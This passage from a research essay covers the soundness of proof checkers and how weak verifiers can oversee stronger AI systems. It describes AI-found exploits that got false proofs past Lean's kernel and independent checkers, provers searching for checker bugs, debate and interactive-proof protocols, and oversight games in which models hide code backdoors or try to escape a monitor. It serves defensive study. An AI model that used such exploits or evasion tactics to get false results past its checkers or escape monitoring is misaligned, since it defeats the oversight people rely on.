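The total is about 51 in a million, so the pair fails about 50 times as often as two independent checkers would. It still fails only about one-twentieth as often as either checker alone.

The next table gives the number of false proofs, out of a million, that every checker accepts, assuming that a shared cause affects all the checkers.

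| Failures with a shared cause | Two checkers | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |

A third checker cuts the number of false proofs accepted by a factor of 1,000 if the checkers fail independently, but if 5% of failures share a cause, it catches only one in 51 of the false proofs that the first two accept. In that case, making the checkers less alike helps much more than adding another of the same kind.

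### Programs written separately

John Knight and Nancy Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail together, in "An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming" (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. A program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

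Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on a couple of inputs.

Some of the programmers shared a wrong idea. For example, some assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. Others made unrelated mistakes that showed up on the same inputs, because some inputs were hard for everyone.

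The experiment is evidence against multiplying the failure rates, but a second program would still have exposed most errors, because most failures involved only one program. The factor of ten probably doesn't carry over to proof checkers, which are very different programs and get far more testing. But logics also have parts that are hard for everyone, and two programmers working separately may well make mistakes in the same part.

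### When the prover looks for errors

A checker's failure rate is an average over some collection of false proofs. Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, and honest mistakes are similar in that nobody picks them for their effect on the checker. But a prover that searches for errors the checker will miss is picking them for that effect.

Suppose one checker has a bug that makes it accept any proof containing the number 3,141,592,653, and a second checker has an unrelated bug that makes it accept any proof containing 2,718,281,828. Proofs written in good faith almost never contain either number, so testers would measure failure rates close to zero and see no sign that the failures are related. But a prover that knows about both bugs can put both numbers into one false proof, and both checkers will accept it every time.

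Even a prover that knows nothing about the bugs can get a false proof accepted by trying many times. If each new false proof has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past both checkers, the prover has a 50% chance of success after about 700,000 attempts. If 5% of failures share a cause, it needs only about 14,000, which is feasible for a program that can run continuously. A model that can read the checkers' source code should need far fewer.

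### The bug hunts of 2026

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 look for proofs of False, a statement that is false by definition. The model found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, two in the independent checker nanoda, and one in Lean4Lean.

Experts had given the model tips, so the experiment doesn't measure what the model could have done alone. It is also a poor way to rank the systems, because the number of bugs anyone finds depends on where they look and for how long. The result for Lean's kernel shows only that this search failed.

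The same month, de Moura wrote that an attacker would need to find the same bug in every kernel. Both this claim and the clean result for Lean's kernel looked much weaker by the end of July.

Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first bug made public that month. An attacker could exploit it only with a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference notes that such a program already had more direct ways to get invalid proofs accepted. The bug did not affect anyone who used comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources.

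On 25 July, three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar, who had also worked on Candle, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. This was the false disproof that got past both Lean's kernel and nanoda, in a version that was a week out of date.

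De Moura explained how the two bugs fitted together in his postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length:

1. A Lean user can define one kind of data in terms of another, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type.
2. If the definition passes along an argument that the other type never uses, the argument disappears from the auxiliary type. The official kernel therefore never checked it.
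3. nanoda did check the argument. But the old version had a gap of its own, because it didn't verify the name of the type when an expression extracted a component from a structure.
4. The disproof put an invalid expression where the official kernel wouldn't look, and chose one that the old nanoda would wrongly accept.

So an attacker can fool two kernels that have different bugs, if one expression can exploit both. This is harder than in the example with the two numbers, because most pairs of real bugs won't be so easy to exploit together, but it is much easier than de Moura's statement in March implied.

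Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean (2026) warned in the release notes that attackers could exploit the bug even against comparator, and urged anyone who handles malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that models had only recently become strong enough to find such bugs. If the model had seen Chen's report, then provers can use published fixes to attack people who haven't updated. If Breitner is right, models may find bugs in several checkers at about the same time, before anyone has fixed them.

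De Moura's view that a second kernel still works was fair for the Collatz proof, because the current version of nanoda did not have the bug that the proof relied on. However, less than four weeks later, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that a second kernel had not caught.

### More bugs in August

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways of proving False. According to the release notes for Lean 4.34.0, all three require a deliberately constructed input, not ordinary source code.

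One involved equality. The kernel stored which expressions it had found equal, and if it had matched a with b and b with c, it treated a and c as equal too. Because the kernel's test for equality is incomplete, a direct comparison of a and c could fail but succeed after the other pairs had been compared. A crafted definition used this inconsistency to make the kernel generate a rule that didn't match its own type. An OpenAI agent turned this into two exploits, and nanoda caught both.

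Another bug made it possible to extract data from a proof, which Lean's kernel must forbid because Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it proceeded as if it were not, instead of rejecting the expression, so the ban did not apply. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean does not have the bug.

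The last was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs. The runtime uses a 32-bit counter to track how many places are using each object, and this counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's data and prove False. nanoda was not affected because it does not use Lean's runtime.

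This table covers the Collatz bug and Selsam's three:

| Bug in Lean | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | Old version accepted the proof through a different bug | Had the same bug |
| Changing answers about equality | Rejected both exploits | No published result |
| Data extracted from a proof | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
| Counter overflow | Not affected | Written in Lean, so it uses the same runtime |

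Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported the affected code from the official kernel. Checkers can also share mistakes through the libraries they use. Some Linux versions of Lean used an old copy of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, old copies of GMP can cause unsound results in rare cases. Only a checker that doesn't depend on GMP would reveal such an error.

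Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs in the kernel and the code around it. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list five of them, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, and three of those five could not get past comparator. An attacker could have used the remaining five of the eight against the official kernel through comparator. An up-to-date nanoda would have stopped four of those, but the false proof about propositions and data would have passed both the official kernel and nanoda.

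One in five is well above the 5% in the example at the start of this section. The figure is very rough because it comes from five bugs and treats each as equally important. Still, it suggests that the 20% row of the first table may fit these two checkers better than the 5% row. Adding Lean4Lean would probably have stopped the remaining false proof, so a third checker can be worth having if it fails in different places from the first two.

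### Paulson's criticism

Paulson responded to the Collatz disproof with *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He said he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow. He objects to the amount of machinery inside Lean's kernel. In a sentence quoted on Hacker News, he writes that only proof calculi with proof objects seem to need everything in the kernel.

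Unlike a mistake in Lean's built-in rules, a mistake in the code that Isabelle and HOL Light use to define new kinds of data can't produce a false theorem, because that code is outside the kernel and builds them from more basic definitions.

The record from the summer supports Paulson. The Collatz bug was in this part of the kernel, and at least four of the twelve kernel changes in version 4.33.0 concern the same part. His criticism also applies to independent checkers, since anyone who writes one for Lean has to implement the same complicated rules. More complicated rules create more places where everyone goes wrong and make it more tempting to port the official code.

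These rules let Lean's kernel calculate directly with the functions that people define. In HOL Light, code outside the kernel has to justify such a calculation one basic step at a time. Moving the rules out of Lean's kernel now would also mean redesigning a system that thousands of projects depend on.

The developers have instead made the kernel check some of its own work. When it generates the rules for calculating with a new kind of data, it now verifies that each rule's result has the right type. Selsam's bug about equality relied on a rule whose result had the wrong type. The developers also capped the numbers the kernel will compute at 128 megabytes, so a short proof can't make it use unlimited time and memory on one enormous number.

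### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was only a few lines long and had Lean's blue check marks beside it. Anthropic's formal proof had taken 13 million lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the short proof was a joke that relied on a real bug, which the company had found while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new way of reviewing code.

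The kernel was not at fault. Lean can prove some statements by calculation, and for speed a user can have it compile the calculation and run it as ordinary machine code. Lean then adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The bug was in a function that takes a slice out of a piece of text:

1. The user asks for a one-byte slice that starts at an astronomically large position, far past the end of the text.
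2. By the function's logical definition, the slice is empty.
3. The compiled version returns the whole text instead.
4. Lean can therefore prove that the slice is empty and also that it isn't. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the contradiction, as would its negation.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

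A second kernel would have found no error in the reasoning, because everything does follow from a false axiom. The defence is to check which axioms a theorem depends on, which Lean can list with one command. For the joke proof, it lists the three standard axioms and an extra one for the compiled calculation. The check marks alone don't show that extra axiom.

### Comparator

The blue check marks are meant for honest work. The Lean Language Reference gives a much stricter procedure for malicious proofs, which it says include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The procedure uses comparator, which exports the finished proof from its sandbox as plain data, checks that the data has a valid format, and runs the proof through the official kernel, the external checker nanoda, or both. Comparator also confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted statement file.

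Much of this protects against attacks that have nothing to do with logic. A hostile proof might change how Lean displays or interprets a statement, or tamper with the user's computer. Hulin's bug needed a program in the same process as the kernel, and comparator never runs the two in the same process. The Collatz bug survived because it was part of the proof itself, so it was included in the exported data.

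The manual lists what users of comparator still have to trust: Lean's logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox, the statement in the trusted file, and the absence of a bug that affects every checker at once. After July, the list should also include the absence of different bugs that one proof can exploit together. Users also have to get genuine copies of the checkers, since an attacker who can replace nanoda doesn't need to find a bug in it.

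### The Lean Kernel Arena

After the Collatz disproof, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs such checkers on the same set of tests. In late November 2026 it had 36 checkers and 277 tests. Of the tests, 97 are invalid proofs, 150 are valid proofs, and 30 are corner cases where either answer is acceptable. The valid proofs range from tiny exercises to all of Mathlib.

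People have written these checkers in Rust, C++, Haskell, Java, COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX. Eleven of them, including the official kernel, answered correctly on all 247 tests that have a right answer. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof.

A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests can only cover mistakes that someone has already thought of, and developers can correct a checker until it passes them. The official kernel's score in November therefore doesn't show how many unknown bugs the kernel has.

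The wrong answers also cluster. Nine checkers accepted invalid proofs, 29 times in all. If those errors had been spread at random over the 97 invalid proofs, more than three would be very unlikely to fall on the same one. Yet six checkers accepted the same invalid proof, which tests the rules for defining one kind of data in terms of another. The official kernel's Collatz bug was in the same area. Two of the six checkers are variants of a single program, so shared code partly explains the overlap. The case may also be hard for everyone, as Knight and Leveson saw.

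There are therefore fewer independent opinions than checkers. All the checkers read the same exported data, which contains the official system's answers to certain questions about each data type. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* says that kiota works out some of these answers itself instead of relying on the file, and that it is "Not a nanoda fork".

Another entry is written in Vow, a programming language designed for AI agents to use. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the entry as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the invalid proofs. If a few AI models write most new checkers, the mistakes those models tend to make could become another shared cause of failure.

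Running extra checkers takes little processor time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes to check Mathlib, nanoda takes 16 minutes, and nano-lean, the fastest checker in the arena, takes 63 seconds. The bigger drawback of requiring every checker to agree is that a single incomplete one, such as Lean4Lean, can block a valid proof.

Independent checkers also help developers find bugs, a benefit that the calculation at the start of this section leaves out. According to a June slide deck from Lean (2026), disagreement between kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". If one checker accepts a false proof and the other rejects it, developers can find the bug and fix it before the prover produces a false proof that both accept. But this only works if someone investigates the disagreement. If an automated system discards every rejected proof and has the prover try again, nobody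 learns about the bug, and the prover gets as many attempts as it needs.

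## Can a weaker checker verify a more capable system?

If a checker had to be as capable as the system it checks, every advance in AI would require a stronger checker, which would then need a checker of its own. Gumbau Mezquita argues in the second part of his June 2026 preprint that this regress applies to AI systems that modify themselves. He presents it as a theorem, whereas Yampolskiy described it informally.

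### Self-modification and towers of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a function on programs, which takes the code of the current version and returns the code of the next. He makes three assumptions about it:

- Two programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically.
- A program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

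His theorem is that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its safety status will stay the same after the next modification. Keeping the same status is a semantic property, because it depends only on what the program does. It is also non-trivial, because a program that never answers has the property and a safe program with an unsafe successor doesn't. Rice's theorem therefore applies.

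His own example contradicts his conclusion that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe too. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and modification produces a successor that ignores every input except 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because no algorithm can decide in general which programs are safe to begin with.

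The conclusion is true of some other modifications. Suppose a program is safe if it answers request 1, and its successor answers request 1 only if the original program would have answered request 2. To predict whether a safe program will stay safe, an algorithm would have to work out whether the program ever answers request 2, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita then considers a tower of supervisors, in which one AI checks the system, another AI checks the first supervisor, and so on. He assumes that each supervisor modifies itself and that its modifications can turn safe programs into unsafe ones. He argues from the earlier theorem that nobody can certify in advance that a supervisor will keep working correctly, and that the same problem applies to any supervisor added above it. A finite tower therefore never gives an unconditional certificate for the system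 at the bottom.

He presents this as a dilemma for anyone who wants AI systems to oversee other AI systems. If a supervisor is weaker than the system it watches, the system can evade it by misbehaving where the supervisor doesn't check. If the supervisor is strong enough to see everything, it is a general AI that nobody can certify. He writes that there is "no safe interior" between the two.

### What the tower leaves out

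The theorem about persistence covers all programs at once, but Gumbau Mezquita applies it to each supervisor as if it made that supervisor's future undecidable. As with Rice's theorem, the lack of a general test doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program. He accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the modifications a system can make. For example, the shop's refund agent might be allowed to rewrite everything except the check around each refund. A short proof then covers all its successors, however capable they become.

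The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, so it also doesn't apply to a tower with a 400-line proof checker at the top. Such a checker is the most obvious candidate for that position, and it doesn't rewrite itself. People still have to decide whether to trust it, but they don't have to predict how it will change.

The claim that a weak supervisor can always be evaded depends on how Gumbau Mezquita defines one. His weak supervisor checks the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, so it misses a modification that changes behaviour only on other inputs. He argues that any supervisor that finishes in finite time must have this limitation. But a proof checker checks a proof about the program without running it, so it can cover infinitely many inputs in finite time, as with the toy access program. It can also be much less capable than whatever found the proof.

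The point about evasion is correct, however, for systems that people know only through tests. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of programs in which version *t* passes every test from 0 to *t* and fails on test *t* + 1. The testers add one test at each stage, and every version gets a perfect score despite being unsafe. Nothing suggests that a real AI would develop in exactly this way, but a perfect score can't rule it out.

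A fixed checker with a written proof therefore avoids both sides of the dilemma. But some claims have no proof short enough to send, and others are about calculations too large for anyone to repeat. A weak verifier may still be able to check these claims by asking questions.

### Interactive proofs

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, her friend can always answer correctly. If they don't, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers in a row give her good evidence that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

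This is an interactive proof. Lecture notes from MIT explain that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff extended the classical notion of proof in two ways in the mid-1980s. They let the verifier exchange messages with the prover, and they let it use random choices and accept a tiny probability of error. The definitions of completeness and soundness change to match:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
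- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier. This chance is the soundness error.

Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. The prover may be far more capable than the verifier, but it can't predict the verifier's random choices.

### The sum-check protocol

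The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. Take the polynomial

g(x, y) = 2xy + x,

and suppose that the prover claims to know the sum of its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the correct sum is 4. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts.

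1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. This gives x + 3x = 4x, which it sends to the verifier.
2. The verifier checks that the message is a straight line in x, as it should be, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum: 0 + 4 = 4.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and works out that 4x is 20 when x is 5. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
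4. The prover sends g(5, y), which is 10y + 5. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 20: 5 + 15 = 20.
5. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and works out that 10y + 5 is 75 when y is 7. It then calculates g(5, 7) from the original polynomial, also gets 75, and accepts.

Now suppose that a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 6. It can't send 4x, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4. It has to send a different line, and from then on it is defending a false claim:

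| | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 4 | 6 |
| First message | 4x | 6x |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| Value at the challenge, 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Second message | 10y + 5 | 20y + 5 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 5 + 25 = 30 |
| Value at the challenge, 7 | 75 | 145 − 97 = 48 |
| The verifier's own value for g(5, 7) | 75 | 75 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

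The dishonest prover passes every check until the last. It would have escaped detection only if one of the verifier's random numbers had been a point where the false line crosses the true one. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance is at most 1 in 97 in each round, or at most about 2% in total. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound, which is the sum of the polynomial's degrees in each variable divided by the number of values the verifier can choose from. With a prime near 10¹⁸ in place of 97, the bound for this example would be about 2 in 10¹⁸.

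The order of the messages is essential. If the prover knew that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 90x + 55. Modulo 97, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, as the false claim requires, but its value at 5 is 20, which is correct. The prover could then answer honestly for the rest of the protocol, and the verifier would accept a false sum.

With two variables, the verifier could just as easily add up the four values itself. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ values, but the verifier only has to do 100 rounds of simple checks and evaluate the polynomial once at the end.

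### IP = PSPACE

Adi Shamir used the same technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have interactive proofs with a fast verifier, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. One such problem is whether a given player can force a win in a complicated game that has to end within a limited number of moves.

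Gumbau Mezquita counts PSPACE problems among his barriers to verification because a monitor working alone would probably need an impossible amount of time to solve the hardest of them. But by Shamir's theorem, a fast monitor can check the answers if a powerful enough prover supplies them and the monitor accepts a tiny risk of error. The two results are compatible because Gumbau Mezquita's verifier must be infallible and work without help.

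Shamir's theorem has demanding conditions:

- The claim must be about a computation with an exact mathematical definition, because the method rewrites the computation's steps as polynomials.
- The verifier must follow the protocol exactly and choose its challenges in a way that the prover can't predict.
- The honest prover may need an enormous amount of computing power. A weaker prover can't make the verifier accept falsehoods, but it may be unable to prove truths.

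The verifier's instructions are short, and researchers have proved the sum-check protocol sound in Isabelle. The computing power the prover needs is a bigger practical difficulty. "Doubly efficient" protocols address this by covering a narrower range of problems, for which the prover can finish in a reasonable time.

### Models that prove their answers

The most direct way to apply interactive proofs to AI is to train a model to be the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that a benchmark score is an average. If a model gets 90% of algebra questions right, a student who asks it one question still doesn't know whether to believe the answer. The paper's "self-proving" model gives an answer and then has to convince a verifier that the answer is correct.

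People write the verifier by hand for a particular task and prove it sound. Amit and colleagues call it "the anchor of trust". Its soundness holds for every input and every model, whereas verifiability, their term for the model's ability to convince the verifier, is only an average. If a model convinces the verifier on 96% of inputs and the soundness error is 0.1%, at least 95.9% of the model's answers are correct. The user also learns which answers to rely on, which is more useful.

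Amit and colleagues propose training such a model either to imitate records of successful conversations with the verifier or by rewarding it whenever the verifier accepts. Rewarding a model for approval is usually risky, because it may learn to win approval without being right, but a sound verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer.

To test this, Amit and colleagues trained a small model to calculate greatest common divisors and prove the results. Suppose the model answers 53 for the numbers 212 and 159. It can prove this by supplying the multipliers 1 and −1, since 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Anything that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so no common divisor is larger. Paper Notes' summary of the work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, gives the best verifiability as 96%. If a proof fails,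 the user has to try again or do without an answer, but doesn't end up with a wrong one.

Finding a greatest common divisor is about as easy to specify as any task. Nobody can write a comparable verifier for many of the other things people want AI systems to do, such as drafting a fair contract.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using human judgement in place of a handwritten verifier. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who could not have found the answer decides which one won.

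Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one too many. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. The correct counts are 41,538 and 36,960, so to reach her total Alice has to give a wrong count for at least one half. Bob picks that half and asks her to split it again. After 20 rounds, they are down to a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

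Irving and his co-authors proved that if both sides play as well as possible, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. Unlike Shamir's theorem, their result still holds if the computation consults a "black box" whose workings nobody can write down, such as a person's opinion. They called such results "analogies only", because they didn't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a program, tried to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

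The theorem assumes that the honest debater can always find the false step. In 2020 Beth Barnes reported that debaters in experiments had found a way to prevent this, now known as an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice falsely claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range but can't tell which. If he has to guess, he will probably pick a range without a factor and lose.

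An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), avoids this by having the debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any step. This gives up most of the benefit of zooming in on one part. The 2025 protocol instead lets Bob admit that he is unsure:

1. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller ones.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims. For the ten ranges, he can say that one of them contains a factor but that each is equally likely to be the one, so each of Alice's claims has a 90% chance of being true.
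3. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They then repeat the process with that claim.
4. Alice earns more the further Bob was from the truth in the direction she named. In the last round, human judgement replaces his probabilities.

If Alice doesn't know where the factor is, she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and picks again, he will be off by about one point. An obfuscated argument therefore earns her very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her reward in this way and takes not much more computing power than hers. But the computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of smaller claims in each round, so that number has to stay small.

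However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by being slightly doubtful about everything. The protocol therefore guarantees success only for honest arguments that are "stable", meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the whole. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority finding still holds even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed. A mathematical proof is much less stable, because one wrong step invalidates it. Debate therefore suits claims that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, while a proof checker is better for long chains of deduction.

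Proofs about verification also need to be checked, as the history of this theorem illustrates. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they are now co-authors of the revised version, dated July 2026.

### Human judgement with a single prover

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which will expose the other. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and ask what a single prover can achieve when the answer depends on many human judgements.

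Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such protocol works for all computations. Suppose the question is whether a lawyer would approve an even number of the 10,000 clauses in a set of contracts. Changing her opinion of any one clause changes the answer, so a verifier has to ask her about every clause.

If the question is whether she would approve at least 90% of the clauses, and the true figure is 95%, a few wrong answers don't change the result. Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the judgements change. For robust computations, the prover first commits to a full list of questions and answers. It then proves that the result follows from the list, and the verifier asks a person about a random sample. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 460 will include at least one wrong answer 99% of the time. The full protocol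 is more complicated, because later questions may depend on earlier answers and the prover might otherwise change the list as it goes.

They argue that robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every single judgement wouldn't mean much. Designers can also make a task more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

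### Measured success rates

These theorems describe what ideal players can do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

- **Mafia:** five villagers discuss and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- **Debate:** a judge reads a three-round debate and picks the correct answer to a question.
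- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** an AI tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and another model narrates.

They rated the models with Elo scores, the system chess players use. A player rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one time in eleven. For each game, they fitted a line showing how skill in each role rises with a model's general ability, which they took from a public leaderboard.

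They then used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 81% overall. Smaller steps are each safer, but there are more of them. With the best number of steps for each game, the estimates for a final system 400 points stronger than the first Guard were:

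| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make a failure at another more likely. The models they used are now well behind the best. They were also only following instructions to misbehave, and a model trained to deceive might do better.

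The fitted lines show that, in the debates the paper focused on, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than Guards, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, not because Guards found them harder to spot.

Even so, oversight that fails about nine times in ten falls far short of a proof. The Guards had no certificates to check and no protocol limiting what a clever opponent could do. They had to rely on their own understanding, and in that case the opponent's greater capability does matter.

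### Where the guarantee is lost

Repetition makes a sum-check verifier more reliable because its chance of error comes from its own random choices. Running the example modulo 97 twice with new challenges cuts the chance that a false claim gets through from about 2% to about 0.04%. Repetition may not help a trained verifier, because its mistakes come from what it learned, and if it wrongly accepts an argument once, it may accept the same argument every time.

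*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies systems in which the verifier is also a trained model, whereas earlier work relied on handwritten verifiers. People can prove a handwritten verifier sound against every prover by analysing its instructions. They usually know a trained verifier's error rate only from examples, and a prover rewarded for convincing it will look for arguments unlike those examples, so testing can't establish that the verifier is sound. Gumbau Mezquita's dilemma is most convincing for trained verifiers, because replacing one with a more capable model gives people another system they know only through tests.

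Debate has a similar gap. The theorem shows that Bob has a good reply to any strategy of Alice's, but he has to learn it in training. If he doesn't, Alice may earn high rewards for false claims.

The assumption that a verifier carries out every check exactly fails when the verifier is human. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops this assumption for a person reviewing a model's answer, and sets separate limits on accepting a false claim and failing to verify a true one. It also doesn't assume that mistakes in different rounds are independent. This is more realistic, but someone has to measure how often people make these mistakes, and the rate may be higher when a capable model is trying to mislead them.

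If a claim has no formal statement, even a perfect verifier has nothing exact to check. For example, no polynomial represents "this contract is fair". Chen and colleagues can still guarantee that an answer matches what human judges would have concluded if asked every question, provided the computation is robust. But if the judges all overlook the same unfair clause, the verifier will approve the contract even when the prover answers every question honestly.

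## What does a checked proof about an AI system leave open?

Even if every checker works perfectly and a proof passes all of them, the theorem may be the wrong one, its assumptions may be false in the real world, or the software that runs the proved program may fail. Researchers have been searching for such errors in verified software for about ten years, and their results suggest where to look first when someone offers a proof about an AI system.

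### Errors around proved programs

Lean-zip is a library for compressing and decompressing files. Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. By one of its main theorems, if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompress the result, you get the original back.

Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, set the AI model Claude to attack the library over a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude relied mainly on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of damaged or random files to see whether it crashes. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzing programs ran the library 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, an impressive result for a kind of software that has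 suffered from such errors for decades. Claude did find two errors outside it:

- **The archive reader.** A ZIP archive records the size of each file inside it. Lean-zip asked for that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the archive, so a 156-byte archive with a false entry of several exabytes made it crash. The usual unzip program makes this comparison. Nobody had proved anything about this part of lean-zip.
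- **Lean's runtime.** To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs some space for its own records. The computer does this addition modulo 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total wraps around to 23, and the program can then write far more than 23 bytes into the space. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this error.

The theorem about getting the original data back also guarantees less than it seems to, since a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send files made in some other way. Lean-zip's developers proved other theorems, including some about the compression format, but a user has to know which theorem covers which situation.

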